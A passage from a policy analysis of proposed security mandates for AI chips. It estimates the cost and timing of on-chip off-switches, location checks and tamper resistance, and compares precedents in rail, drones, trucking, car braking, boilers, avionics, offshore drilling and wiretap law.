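A later standard would be expensive to meet if it required new circuits on the chip itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed public design for such a control. It proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, each running its own version of offline licensing. Whoever authorises the chip's use must sign each licence for a random number that the block has just generated, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. When the allowance under the licence runs out, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as routing data left or right. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

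The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. The arithmetic for 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, is:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%.

So Petrie's figure is right if the blocks are as small as he says and take up space in proportion to their transistors. Ansari thinks the budget looks tight once designers add protection against glitches and against attackers who read secrets from a circuit's power use. But even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors.

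The extra silicon would cost very little. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) relays a press report that wafers made with TSMC's 2-nanometre process cost about $30,000 each. If about 60 large AI chips fit on a wafer, each chip uses $500 of silicon, and the extra 0.5% would cost $2.50, compared with a price of around $25,000 for an H100.

The main expense would be changing the chip's design. A chip factory prints each layer of a chip through a stencil called a mask, and every new design needs its own set of masks. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* put the cost of a set at more than $10 million for a 7-nanometre chip and projected that it would approach $40 million at 3 nanometres. AI chips moved to the 3-nanometre process between late 2025 and 2026. Engineers must also verify that the altered chip works before the factory mass-produces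 it.

Adding a security feature should cost much less than the $725 million often cited for designing a 2nm chip. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that figure, an estimate by the consultancy International Business Strategies that includes about $314 million for software and about $154 million for verification. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* explains that the estimate assumes a company starting from scratch, with no existing designs to reuse. Nvidia and AMD have plenty of designs to reuse, and most of the software would not change if a chip had better-protected keys.

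The cost to chipmakers depends heavily on when the standard arrives. Nvidia aims to release a new generation of AI chips about every year, and each one needs a new design and new masks anyway. If a requirement arrives before engineers fix the next design, the company pays only for the extra circuits and for testing them. If it arrives after the masks are made, the company may need a new set and must repeat part of the verification. It may also have to wait for factory capacity. *Foundryecosystem Report*, by Lapedus, describes acute shortages of capacity for 3-nanometre chips. A few months without a product to export could easily cost a leading chipmaker more than the masks.

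#### How long new silicon takes

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne and colleagues, estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could harden their chips enough for governance with 18 months to 4 years of work. It identified tamper protection as the main technical challenge. Ansari reports that the same estimate includes a further 4 years before enough of the world's chips have the new features, which brings the total to 5.5 to 8 years.

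Petrie and Aarne later estimated that changing all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. This agrees fairly well with the earlier estimate, but Aarne worked on both, so they are not independent. The design times are at least consistent with ordinary practice. In Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost*, an executive at the chip-software company Ansys said that a new Apple chip takes 18 months and hundreds of designers.

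If chipmakers started in January 2027, the two estimates together would put wide deployment between late 2030 and the end of 2034. A treaty that limits AI training would need most of the chips in use to have the new features, but an export rule could start to work as soon as the first compliant generation ships, because it applies to chips as they leave the country. Millions of older chips would remain outside the rule. Petrie and Aarne assume in their displacement figure that companies keep adding computing power at the recent rate. If that growth slows, old chips will stay important for longer.

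### The export chips that Nvidia had to redesign

Nvidia has already built chips to fit a government rule that later changed. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing performance with fast links to other chips. Within about a month Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in March 2023. In October 2023 the government dropped the test of link speed and judged chips by their computing performance, in total and relative to their area, so the restrictions now covered both the A800 and the H800.

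Nvidia then produced the H20, which had far less computing power but kept its fast memory. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, this time because of its memory and link speeds, and restricted AMD's MI308. Tom's Hardware reports write-offs of $5.5 billion for Nvidia and $800 million for AMD.

Those sums were the companies' first estimates of their losses on chips and parts that they had already made or promised to buy. They don't measure the cost of redesign, although they are often presented as the cost of a changing rule. Nvidia's eventual charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials. It also said that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. Neither figure includes what Nvidia spent on designing the H20.

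These cases support the friction argument less than they appear to. The government tightened its thresholds to stop sales of chips that met the old ones, so no agreement between Nvidia and AMD would have kept the H20 from being restricted. A security standard is different, because the government wants chips to meet it and then be sold.

The speed of the redesigns is also a poor guide to how quickly chipmakers could meet a government standard. Nvidia could offer the A800 so soon because it only had to slow down part of an existing chip. A standard for location or tamper resistance would require chipmakers to add features. A location check in firmware might be nearly as quick to add, but protected circuits would take longer.

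The write-offs show that a sudden rule can make finished stock unsaleable, a cost that discussions of redesign tend to leave out. The H20 was especially vulnerable because Nvidia had weakened it for China, and customers elsewhere had better options. But stock that lacked a required firmware feature could be updated, and chips that lacked required circuits could still be sold to buyers in the United States, where the Chip Security Act would not apply. A reasonable notice period would reduce the loss further, and the government could easily provide one.

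### When early agreement pays

Whether chipmakers should agree on a design early depends on these costs and the chance of having to pay them. Suppose an early common design costs *c*. Under a later mandate, refitting a proprietary design would cost *R*, and refitting the common one would cost *r*. The chance of a mandate is *p*, and the chance that the mandate follows the common standard is *a*.

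A company that keeps its own design expects to pay *pR*. A company that joins the common design pays *c* now. If the mandate follows the common standard, it pays *r* later, and if the mandate takes some other form, it pays *R* like everyone else. Its expected cost is

*c* + *p*[*ar* + (1 − *a*)*R*].

Early agreement is cheaper when this is less than *pR*, which simplifies to

*c* < *p* × *a* × (*R* − *r*).

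In an invented example, *c* is $50 million, *R* is $600 million, *r* is $100 million and *a* is 0.5. Then *p* must exceed 50 ÷ (0.5 × 500), or 20%. With these figures, a chipmaker should join even if it thinks a mandate is fairly unlikely.

The result is sensitive to the inputs, all of which are invented here.

| Case | *c* | *R* | *r* | *a* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large silicon redesign | 50 | 600 | 100 | 0.5 | 20% |
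| The same, but the government is less likely to adopt the standard | 50 | 600 | 100 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Smaller silicon redesign | 50 | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Software change | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 200% |

The last two cases would require a probability above 100%, so early agreement is never worth its cost in them, at least as insurance against a mandate. The $600 million in the first case is a high figure that favors the friction argument, since it is close to the estimate for designing an entire chip from scratch.

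The formula does not account for a dollar saved later being worth less than a dollar spent now. If the mandate is four years away and a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, the threshold in the first case rises from 20% to about 29%.

The formula assumes that a mandate would force every proprietary design to change, so *p* should be the chance of such a mandate, not the chance that the Chip Security Act passes. If there were an 80% chance of some mandate, and a 50% chance that it would leave existing designs alone, *p* would be 40%.

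The right value of *p* also differs between companies. Nvidia's is lower than its rivals' because the government may well accept the system Nvidia already has. A smaller chipmaker can't expect the government to accept its own system, so it has more to gain from a common standard.

### Which mechanisms carry the risk

A later government standard for location checks based on timing carries little risk of a costly redesign, unless it requires the checks to withstand an attack on the chip's keys. The risk is also small for report formats, reference values and the other parts of attestation that chipmakers still handle separately.

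Attestation across thousands of GPUs is riskier, because it would probably need encryption circuits on the links between chips. The cost of changing a licensing system would depend on its design. A simple version can run in firmware, and a chipmaker could adapt it to a new licence format fairly cheaply. Petrie's security blocks would be harder to change, because he would build the authoriser's public key permanently into the circuit so that nobody could substitute another. If Nvidia made chips that obeyed its own key and Congress later wanted Commerce to issue the licences, Nvidia would have to sign licences on Commerce's behalf, hand over the private key or make new chips. The bill does not direct Commerce to require off-switches of this kind, so this conflict is a remote prospect.

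Tamper resistance carries the most serious risk because it is the requirement that a government is most likely to add and that current chips are least able to meet. A company that waits for the final rule before starting development may miss a generation or two of products. Under the bill's second stage, Commerce could impose a requirement within two years of completing a study, while CNAS estimates that developing the hardware could take up to four years.

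Chipmakers can lower this risk by agreeing to build in hardware that would be useful under almost any standard, such as circuits that detect glitches, better-protected storage for keys and a small security processor with room for new firmware, and leaving the rules to software. A later government standard would then be much cheaper to meet, even if it differed from what they had expected. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest making key parts of a chip from reconfigurable logic, circuits whose function engineers can change after manufacture, where performance allows. These circuits would be somewhat slower and take up more chip area. A flexible component can also be attacked in more ways, so it would need outside testing before anyone relied on it.

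## Industries where a government standard arrived after the designs

The costs of redesigning AI chips are still forecasts, but four American industries have already had to adapt existing equipment to a later federal requirement. Railways, drone makers, suppliers of truck recorders and carmakers had all developed a safety or tracking feature before the government specified its own version. They then had to change what they had built and add new functions to it. The friction argument concerns only the cost of changing the existing design, so the relevant figure is that cost's share of the total.

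### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train automatically if the driver is about to pass a stop signal, break a speed limit, enter a work zone or run through a wrongly set switch. A computer on the locomotive compares the train's position and speed with the limits ahead, works out how much distance the train needs to stop, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't do so in time.

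By 2008 several railways had their own train control systems. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, used transponders fixed to the track to locate trains on parts of its Northeast Corridor. The freight railway BNSF had a system based on satellite positioning and radio, and CSX, Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific were developing others. American railways constantly run trains over each other's lines, but a locomotive fitted for one system could not work with another.

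In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous freight. The law did not choose a design, but it required the systems to be interoperable, so that a locomotive would respond to the system of whichever railway owned the track without stopping at the boundary.

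The four big freight railways settled on a common system derived from BNSF's and on a shared radio band. Amtrak kept its own system but changed its data radios. Two incompatible families of PTC therefore remained in use after the mandate, and some freight locomotives that used Amtrak's corridor needed equipment for both.

Most railways missed the deadline. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that only one of the four large freight railways it examined expected to finish on time. Much of the software and radio equipment was new, and few suppliers could make it. That year the Federal Communications Commission also told the railways to stop putting up about 22,000 antenna structures until it decided how to review their effect on historic and tribal sites. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two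 more years for railways that met certain conditions. The railways finished in December 2020, 12 years after the law and five years after the original deadline.

In its 2010 rule, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) estimated that positive train control would cost $13.2 billion over 20 years, with future costs discounted by 3% a year. Maintenance made up about $8.4 billion, trackside equipment $2.9 billion, equipment on trains $1.6 billion, and development and central offices less than $0.3 billion. The agency expected accident savings of about $0.7 billion. The industry's trade associations later put spending at about $11.5 billion for the big freight railways and more than $4 billion for commuter lines. Together, these are roughly three times the FRA's estimate for everything except maintenance, although the FRA's figures were discounted and the industry's were not.

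Most of this spending would have been necessary with any design, because most of the network had no PTC at all. Making systems compatible falls largely under development, which was about 2% of the FRA's estimate. The overrun suggests that 2% was too low, but even if the share was several times higher, most of the money would still have gone to trackside equipment, locomotive computers and maintenance. Interoperability probably added more to the schedule than to the cost. A railway could not finish until its neighbours' locomotives worked on its track, so one company's delay held up others.

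### Drone Remote ID

In 2017 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the American market for small drones, launched a receiver called AeroScope for police forces and airports. It picked up a signal that DJI drones already broadcast, containing the drone's serial number, position and speed and the pilot's location. The system was proprietary, identifying only DJI's drones, and DJI controlled the sale of the receivers. DJI said the signal was encrypted, then admitted in 2022 that it was not.

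The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its own Remote ID rule in January 2021. It requires nearly every drone that needs registration to broadcast similar information about once a second, in a form that an ordinary phone can receive, which in practice means Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. DJI's existing signal carried most of the required information but did not use a format that met the rule.

A company that had prepared for the FAA's draft would also have designed for a requirement that never took effect. The 2019 proposal would have required many drones to report over the internet as well as by radio, but the agency dropped the internet requirement after receiving more than 50,000 comments.

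The FAA's final Remote ID rule for drones was mainly a performance standard. It left industry to propose detailed technical methods, which the FAA could accept. ASTM International, a private standards body, revised its existing Remote ID standard to fit the rule. The FAA accepted the new version, with some additions, in August 2022, about five weeks before manufacturers had to comply. It then delayed enforcement until December.

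DJI made many of its recent models compliant through a firmware update, because their radios could already send the right kind of signal. Drones without suitable hardware needed an add-on broadcast module, unless their owners flew only in approved areas. The FAA expected the whole rule to cost roughly $200 million over ten years. Pilots were supposed to comply by September 2023, but modules were scarce and the FAA had been slow to approve flying areas, so it delayed full enforcement until 16 March 2024, three years and two months after the final rule.

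DJI's change of format was thus a small part of the cost. Owners and manufacturers whose drones had never broadcast anything bore more of it. GAO reported in 2024 that many police forces knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA had no clear timetable for giving them a tool to link a signal to a drone's registered owner. An export agency could have the same problem if chips sent it location reports before it had a system to check them.

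### Electronic truck logs

US law limits how long truck drivers may work without rest. From 1988, companies could record drivers' hours with an automatic on-board recording device instead of a paper log. Suppliers sold these devices as part of their own fleet-management systems, with different displays and file formats, so roadside inspectors often had to read the hours off an unfamiliar screen in the cab.

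The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) first tried to require electronic recorders for companies with poor compliance records. A court threw out that rule in 2011 because the agency had not properly considered whether companies would use the devices to harass drivers. Congress ordered a broader mandate the next year, and the agency published it in December 2015.

The new specification for electronic logging devices (ELDs) was much closer to a design standard than the railway or drone rules. An ELD must connect to the engine, switch to driving time once the truck is moving, and record the truck's location at least every hour during driving. It must also keep the original entry when somebody edits the log, and produce a standard file that an inspector's software can read. Older recorders generally did not do all of this.

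Companies had to use ELDs from December 2017, but a truck that already had an older recorder could keep it until December 2019. Suppliers therefore had four years from the final rule to update or replace their earlier products. Many could do this with new software, though some devices needed new hardware. The extension also led some companies to install the older type shortly before the 2017 deadline to gain two more years. Chip buyers might similarly stock up on older models before a new security requirement took effect.

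Among these cases, FMCSA's impact analysis most clearly separates the cost of replacing existing devices from the cost of adding the required function. It estimated a total cost of about $1.8 billion a year, including about $1 billion for new devices and only about $2 million, or roughly 0.1% of the total, for replacing old recorders. The replacement figure is a forecast, and the long grace period helped keep it low because many of the old devices would have reached the end of their lives anyway.

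Almost all the rest, nearly $800 million a year, was the cost of obeying the limits on working hours. Companies whose drivers had understated their hours on paper would need more drivers or trucks to move the same goods. For a chipmaker, the equivalent cost would be the sales it loses when a location check works.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) let manufacturers certify their own electronic logging devices. It has since removed many of them from its approved list, so trucking companies that use those devices have to buy replacements. The specification may change again, since Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* reported in 2026 that further logging requirements were on the Transportation Department's agenda.

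### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision. It warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver does nothing, or brakes harder if the driver has not braked enough.

Carmakers had a shared voluntary standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB). In March 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, announced that 20 manufacturers had committed to making low-speed AEB standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. Together, the manufacturers had more than 99% of the US market. About 90% of the cars built in 2022 had some form of AEB, and Automotive Fleet reports that the companies reached their target by the end of 2023. IIHS expected the commitment to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries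 by 2025.

Congress nevertheless ordered a binding standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. NHTSA explained in the rule that the voluntary tests did not cover speeds above 40 km/h (25 mph), where the great majority of deaths and injuries happen. It added that the commitment concerned rear-end crashes, while pedestrian deaths were rising and 77% of them happened in the dark.

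The 2016 commitment required a car to slow down in certain tests. The 2024 rule requires it to avoid touching the vehicle ahead in tests at up to 100 km/h, and to avoid pedestrians by day and night. The braking system must also work at up to 145 km/h for vehicles and 73 km/h for pedestrians. Manufacturers may choose their own sensors and decide when the brakes come on. The original deadline was September 2029, a year later than the agency first proposed.

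#### The rival cost estimates

NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost $354 million a year, or about $23 for each new vehicle, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024). It expected the rule to prevent at least 362 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries a year. That is about $1 million for each life saved, even without counting the injuries prevented.

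The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, surveyed its members and estimated a cost of $200 to $4,200 per vehicle. NHTSA's estimate implies about 15 million new vehicles a year, so even the lowest industry figure would total around $3 billion a year if it applied to all of them.

NHTSA answered the Alliance that November in a second document with the same title, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). It pointed out that the industry's figures included lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and displays projected onto the windscreen. These accounted for much of the higher figure, but the rule requires neither. NHTSA thought the cheapest way to comply was to tune and recalibrate existing systems, and it assumed that 5% of new vehicles would need an extra radar.

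That 5% is the weakest part of NHTSA's estimate. The Alliance said the agency had misunderstood what Bosch, a large supplier of these systems, had told it, and Bosch wrote in to clarify the figure. Volkswagen said its vacuum-assisted brakes could not reasonably meet the requirements and that detecting pedestrians in the dark might require infrared cameras. NHTSA replied that the rule would still be well worth its cost if half of all new vehicles needed radar and every one needed new software. That is a good defence of the rule, but it doesn't show that the $23 estimate is accurate. The true average is probably higher than NHTSA's figure and far below the top of the industry's range.

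The Alliance and NHTSA also interpreted the same test results differently. Only one of the 2023 models NHTSA tested avoided the vehicle ahead in every scenario, and it still failed some runs of the hardest test. The Alliance took this as evidence that the standard was impracticable. NHTSA pointed out that the car cost less than the market average and that its maker had not designed it to meet the rule. Performance was also improving quickly. In an IIHS test at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car every time rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

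#### The conflict with Europe's rule

Carmakers asked NHTSA to adopt Europe's standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), according to Fox Business' *Automakers call for 'practically impossible' automatic emergency braking rule to be reconsidered*. Europe allows cars to have a control that switches AEB off, while the American rule bans any control whose only purpose is to do so. Volkswagen offered data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, showing that drivers had switched AEB off more than ten times in only 0.2% of them. NHTSA replied that American roads and drivers differ, and that matching foreign rules was not enough reason to allow the control.

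This dispute is more purely about design than the argument over speeds. A company that sells the same model on both continents has to maintain two versions of the system, even though the model already has automatic emergency braking (AEB) on both. Gomes has raised the same risk for AI chips.

#### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained in its *Statement on NHTSA’s Rejection of Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2024) that NHTSA had discarded a ten-year partnership. It said carmakers had invested a billion dollars in automatic emergency braking and had already kept their promise. It predicted that the new standard would make cars brake unpredictably and frustrate drivers.

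On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the automatic emergency braking rule. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* objected that the systems still varied widely between models, and that many were unreliable at higher speeds or in detecting pedestrians at night. The new Trump administration then began reviewing the rule, and the court put the case on hold at the end of February. It was still on hold in spring 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, and the 2029 deadline remained in force.

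On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers to September 2031. The change is still a proposal, with 60 days for comments, although the announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is worded as if it were final. The agency said the technology had progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

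NHTSA also worries that carmakers could be left with vehicles they cannot certify and so cannot sell. In the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency points out that companies make engineering decisions years before a car goes on sale. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it odd that an industry with AEB in 90% of its new cars would need seven years to comply, and that the same department is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

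The new test results count against NHTSA's earlier confidence that tuning would be enough. But they are weak evidence that the standard is impossible to meet, because the tested cars went on sale years before the deadline. If the delay goes through, large carmakers will have more than seven years from the final rule to comply.

### How much the clash of designs cost

| | What had to change | Time from law or final rule to full compliance | Cost of the clash of designs |
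|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control | Software, radios, locomotives and trackside equipment | 12 years | Probably a small share of the money, but a larger share of the delay |
| Drone Remote ID | Firmware on recent DJI models, add-on modules for many other drones | 3 years 2 months | Small for DJI |
| Electronic truck logs | Software or a new recorder | 4 years | About 0.1% in the official forecast |
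| Automatic emergency braking | Calibration, with new sensors or brakes on some models | At least 5 years 4 months, or 7 years 4 months if NHTSA extends the deadline | Hard to separate from better braking |

In all four cases, the safety function itself seems to account for most of the cost. Railways had to equip track that had no automatic braking, truck companies had to buy recorders to replace paper, and carmakers had to detect pedestrians at night. An early common standard would have required the same spending, only sooner. A chipmaker that blamed its whole compliance cost on the standard's late arrival would therefore overestimate how much it could save by agreeing on a design early.

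Nearly the entire car industry had adopted the same voluntary commitment, which NHTSA had helped to announce, yet eight years later NHTSA demanded much more. A government may accept a modest standard for a while and then decide that it is too weak. The earlier work still helped, since cars that already have cameras, radar and automatic brakes are easier to upgrade. But the industry also used its commitment as an argument against the stricter rule.

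Remote ID supports the friction argument better. ASTM's first standard didn't match the final rule, but its committee already had a draft and a group of engineers ready to revise it. The FAA accepted the revised standard 19 months after publishing the rule, and DJI could then adapt its drones through firmware. A shared format for chip location reports could be revised and accepted in the same way if the Commerce Department wanted changes.

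### Where AI chips differ

Locomotives last for decades, and the average car on American roads is more than 12 years old. NHTSA's rule covers only new cars, so older ones without good automatic emergency braking will remain in traffic into the 2040s. AI chips are used in frontier training for only a few years, so a government willing to wait can let most old chips go out of use without paying for a retrofit. But the stock of AI chips also grows much faster than the number of locomotives or cars, so a two-year delay, modest compared with the delays in these cases, could leave a large share of the world's computing power outside the standard.

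AI chips already in use are also easier to reach in some ways. The truck rule affected very many companies, many with only a few vehicles, and owners of older drones had to find and buy their own modules. One manufacturer could prepare a firmware update for most of the AI chip market, although some owners would refuse to install it.

Interoperability would also be less demanding for chips. A BNSF locomotive has to work with Union Pacific's signals at full speed, but an Nvidia GPU doesn't have to work with AMD's location system. The 12 years railways took are a poor guide to how long a common location format would take. They may be a better guide for encrypted links between thousands of chips, which do have to work together.

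The most important difference between these industries and AI chips is that a chip's owner may be hostile to the standard. A railway doesn't want its trains to collide, and few drivers want their brakes to fail. Truck drivers and drone pilots are closer comparisons, because drivers who are paid by the mile can gain by hiding their hours, and a pilot who means to break the law has a reason to disable the drone's broadcast. But police and inspectors can stop a truck at the roadside or confiscate a drone, whereas a smuggled chip may be used only in a Chinese data centre that no American official can enter. Neither the truck nor the drone standard had to protect against an owner with that much freedom to tamper, so their modest costs are weak evidence about the price of tamper-resistant chips.

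## Industries where government took over the industry's own standard

A government that wants a binding standard can sometimes adopt one that industry has already written. American regulators based their rules for boilers, aircraft electronics, offshore drilling and telephone wiretaps largely on documents that industry bodies had published. Companies that already followed those documents had less to change, although regulators often accepted only part of the text or added to it.

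### How a private standard becomes binding

An agency that incorporates a private standard by reference normally cites a particular edition in its regulation. That edition remains the law until the agency amends its rule, even if the standards body has published a newer one. According to Bremer (2013), the text must be "reasonably available" to the people it affects. The Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal of regulations, must also approve the incorporation.

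The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in place of their own, and the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) sets out how. To qualify, a standards body must be open to interested parties and prevent any single interest from dominating. It must give objectors a fair hearing, allow appeals and seek general agreement. If a standard relies on patents, their owners must agree to license them on reasonable terms.

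But an agency can refuse a consensus standard if using it would be unlawful or "impractical". The Circular defines "impractical" broadly enough to cover any standard that would not serve the agency's needs. The agency must explain its choice in a report submitted through NIST. The agency keeps its power to decide how much protection the public needs, and the Circular gives companies no new grounds to sue.

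Agencies seldom report using a government standard where a consensus standard is available. The *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) counts 83 such standards in use, including two new ones in the 2024 financial year. In one older case, the Consumer Product Safety Commission went beyond an industry standard for bunk beds to protect children from getting trapped. The count excludes the Defense Department and NASA, and agencies don't have to report cases where no similar private standard exists.

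Caliptra might not qualify as a consensus standard, because four founding companies decide its major technical issues. Commerce could still use it, since the Circular allows other widely used private standards when no suitable consensus standard exists. SPDM is more likely to qualify now that ISO and IEC have adopted it. The Circular also says that trade agreements require agencies to base technical regulations on international standards unless these would be ineffective.

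The preference for private standards may matter little for export controls. Kerry notes that the White House, in its standards strategy, called the federal government "uniquely suited" to lead on national security. He urges officials to interpret that exception narrowly, but even a narrow interpretation covers a rule meant to keep chips from foreign militaries.

### Boilers

Steam boilers were a common cause of industrial deaths in the 19th century. Engineers founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in 1880. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports 159 boiler explosions in the United States that year. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117.

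State governments set rules for boilers before engineers did. Massachusetts issued its rules in 1907 and Ohio followed in 1911, so a manufacturer that sold across state lines might have to meet different rules in each state. ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a common code. According to ASME, the president of a boiler company proposed the committee, and a former member of the Massachusetts boiler board chaired it. The committee published the 114-page code in 1915.

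ASME then gave the adopting governments a role in maintaining the code. In 1916 it set up a committee made up only of representatives of states and cities that had adopted the code or soon would, according to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*. In 1919, state chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose goals were "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". According to an ASME history from the early 2000s, 49 of the 50 states had written parts of the code into law.

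Boilers are the best precedent for an industry agreeing on a standard to avoid conflicting government rules. But the process started only after a disaster and a first state law, and boiler owners had strong reasons to prevent explosions.

The code's legal status also gave the committee's members power over their competitors. ASCE's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) describes the best-known abuse. The code required a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water fell too low. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for these devices, asked ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay, like the one its rival Hydrolevel was selling, would comply. A McDonnell & Miller executive on the relevant committee helped draft the inquiry, and the committee's chairman sent a reply that made Hydrolevel's product look unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then showed the reply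 to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under competition law.

The same could happen with chips if Nvidia's engineers sat on a committee that decided whether AMD's location check met a federal requirement. The committee could write a fair standard and still interpret it unfairly, so Commerce would need to keep final authority over how it is interpreted.

### Aircraft electronics

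DO-254 is a guide to designing electronic hardware for aircraft. RTCA, a non-profit body in which manufacturers, airlines and regulators work together, published it in April 2000 alongside an identical European document. A company first assigns each piece of hardware a level from A, where a failure could cause a crash, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The company then plans the design, writes the requirements, traces each one to the finished circuit, and records the tests. The higher levels require more evidence, some of it from people who did not design the hardware.

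In 2005 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepted DO-254 as one way to show that certain custom chips comply with its safety regulations. A manufacturer may use another method if it persuades the FAA that the method is good enough, but most follow DO-254 because they know the agency will accept it.

Adoption was relatively smooth, partly because FAA staff had helped write DO-254 and partly because the agency applied it only to custom devices, such as programmable logic, and not to the other electronics the document covered. The FAA did not issue its main revision, which added guidance on complex off-the-shelf devices, until 2022, when DO-254 was 22 years old. The delay did less harm than it would have under a rigid mandate, because the FAA accepted DO-254 as one means of compliance, so manufacturers could propose newer methods in the meantime.

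Commerce could treat a shared chip standard the same way. It would state the result it wanted, accept the standard as one way to achieve it, and let a chipmaker with a different design prove that its design worked as well. But Commerce would need engineers who could judge the alternatives, and BIS has few staff.

### Offshore drilling

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade body, published Recommended Practice 75 in 1993. It covers how companies manage offshore safety, for example by analysing hazards, controlling changes to equipment, training workers and investigating accidents. The federal regulator encouraged companies to follow it, and in 2009 proposed to require only four of its elements.

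The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. That October the regulator made the whole of Recommended Practice 75 compulsory and gave companies 13 months to comply. It could act so quickly because the text already existed and many companies had used it for years. In 2013 it added its own requirements, including a right for any worker to stop dangerous work and, from 2015, independent audits.

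The faster approach was less rigorous. The national commission that investigated the spill found that API's safety standards had increasingly reflected what almost every operator could already achieve rather than the industry's best practice. API also lobbied for the companies its standards covered. The commission concluded that the standards' weaknesses had spread into federal regulation because the regulator relied on them for its own rules.

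Mueller and Yoo accept that industry can capture private standards but think good institutional design can manage the problem. Offshore drilling suggests that the regulator also needs enough expertise of its own to notice when a standard is too weak. An agency that rushes to adopt a standard after a disaster is poorly equipped to do that. Commerce could face the same pressure to rush if investigators traced a military attack to a cluster of smuggled chips.

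### The wiretap law

The closest parallel to a security mandate for AI chips is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in October 1994. Telephone companies were moving to digital switches and adding features such as call forwarding, and the FBI feared these changes would leave it unable to wiretap calls. The wiretap capability it wanted would serve the government and not the customer, as would a location check on a chip.

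CALEA specified functions but left the design of equipment to industry, and barred the police from requiring any specific design. When the police had a court order or other lawful authority, a telephone company had to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and the data about them, such as the numbers dialled. It had to deliver both in a usable form, without alerting the suspect or exposing other people's calls.

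Industry bodies could publish technical standards for these functions. BrightRidge's *Consumer Guide* explains that a company that followed one gained a "safe harbor", meaning regulators would presume it had complied. Following the standard was optional, and the FCC, the federal communications regulator, lets a carrier develop its own system or buy one from an outside company, such as an equipment maker.

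Anyone who thought an industry standard was deficient, including a government agency, could ask the FCC to set the requirements by rule. The FCC then had to choose cost-effective methods, protect the privacy of communications that the police had no authority to intercept, limit the cost to household customers, and allow reasonable time for the transition.

#### The dispute over the standard

The industry published its standard, J-STD-025, in December 1997, more than three years after the law passed and only ten months before the original deadline. The FBI objected that the standard lacked nine capabilities, which became known as the "punch list". According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, the FBI considered them necessary to meet the law's requirements. One would let agents keep listening to a conference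 call after the suspect who set it up had left. Another would capture digits dialled after a call connected, which could include a second telephone number or a bank PIN.

Privacy groups thought the standard already went too far. They objected to features that reported a mobile phone's location and to those that covered data sent in packets, as internet traffic is.

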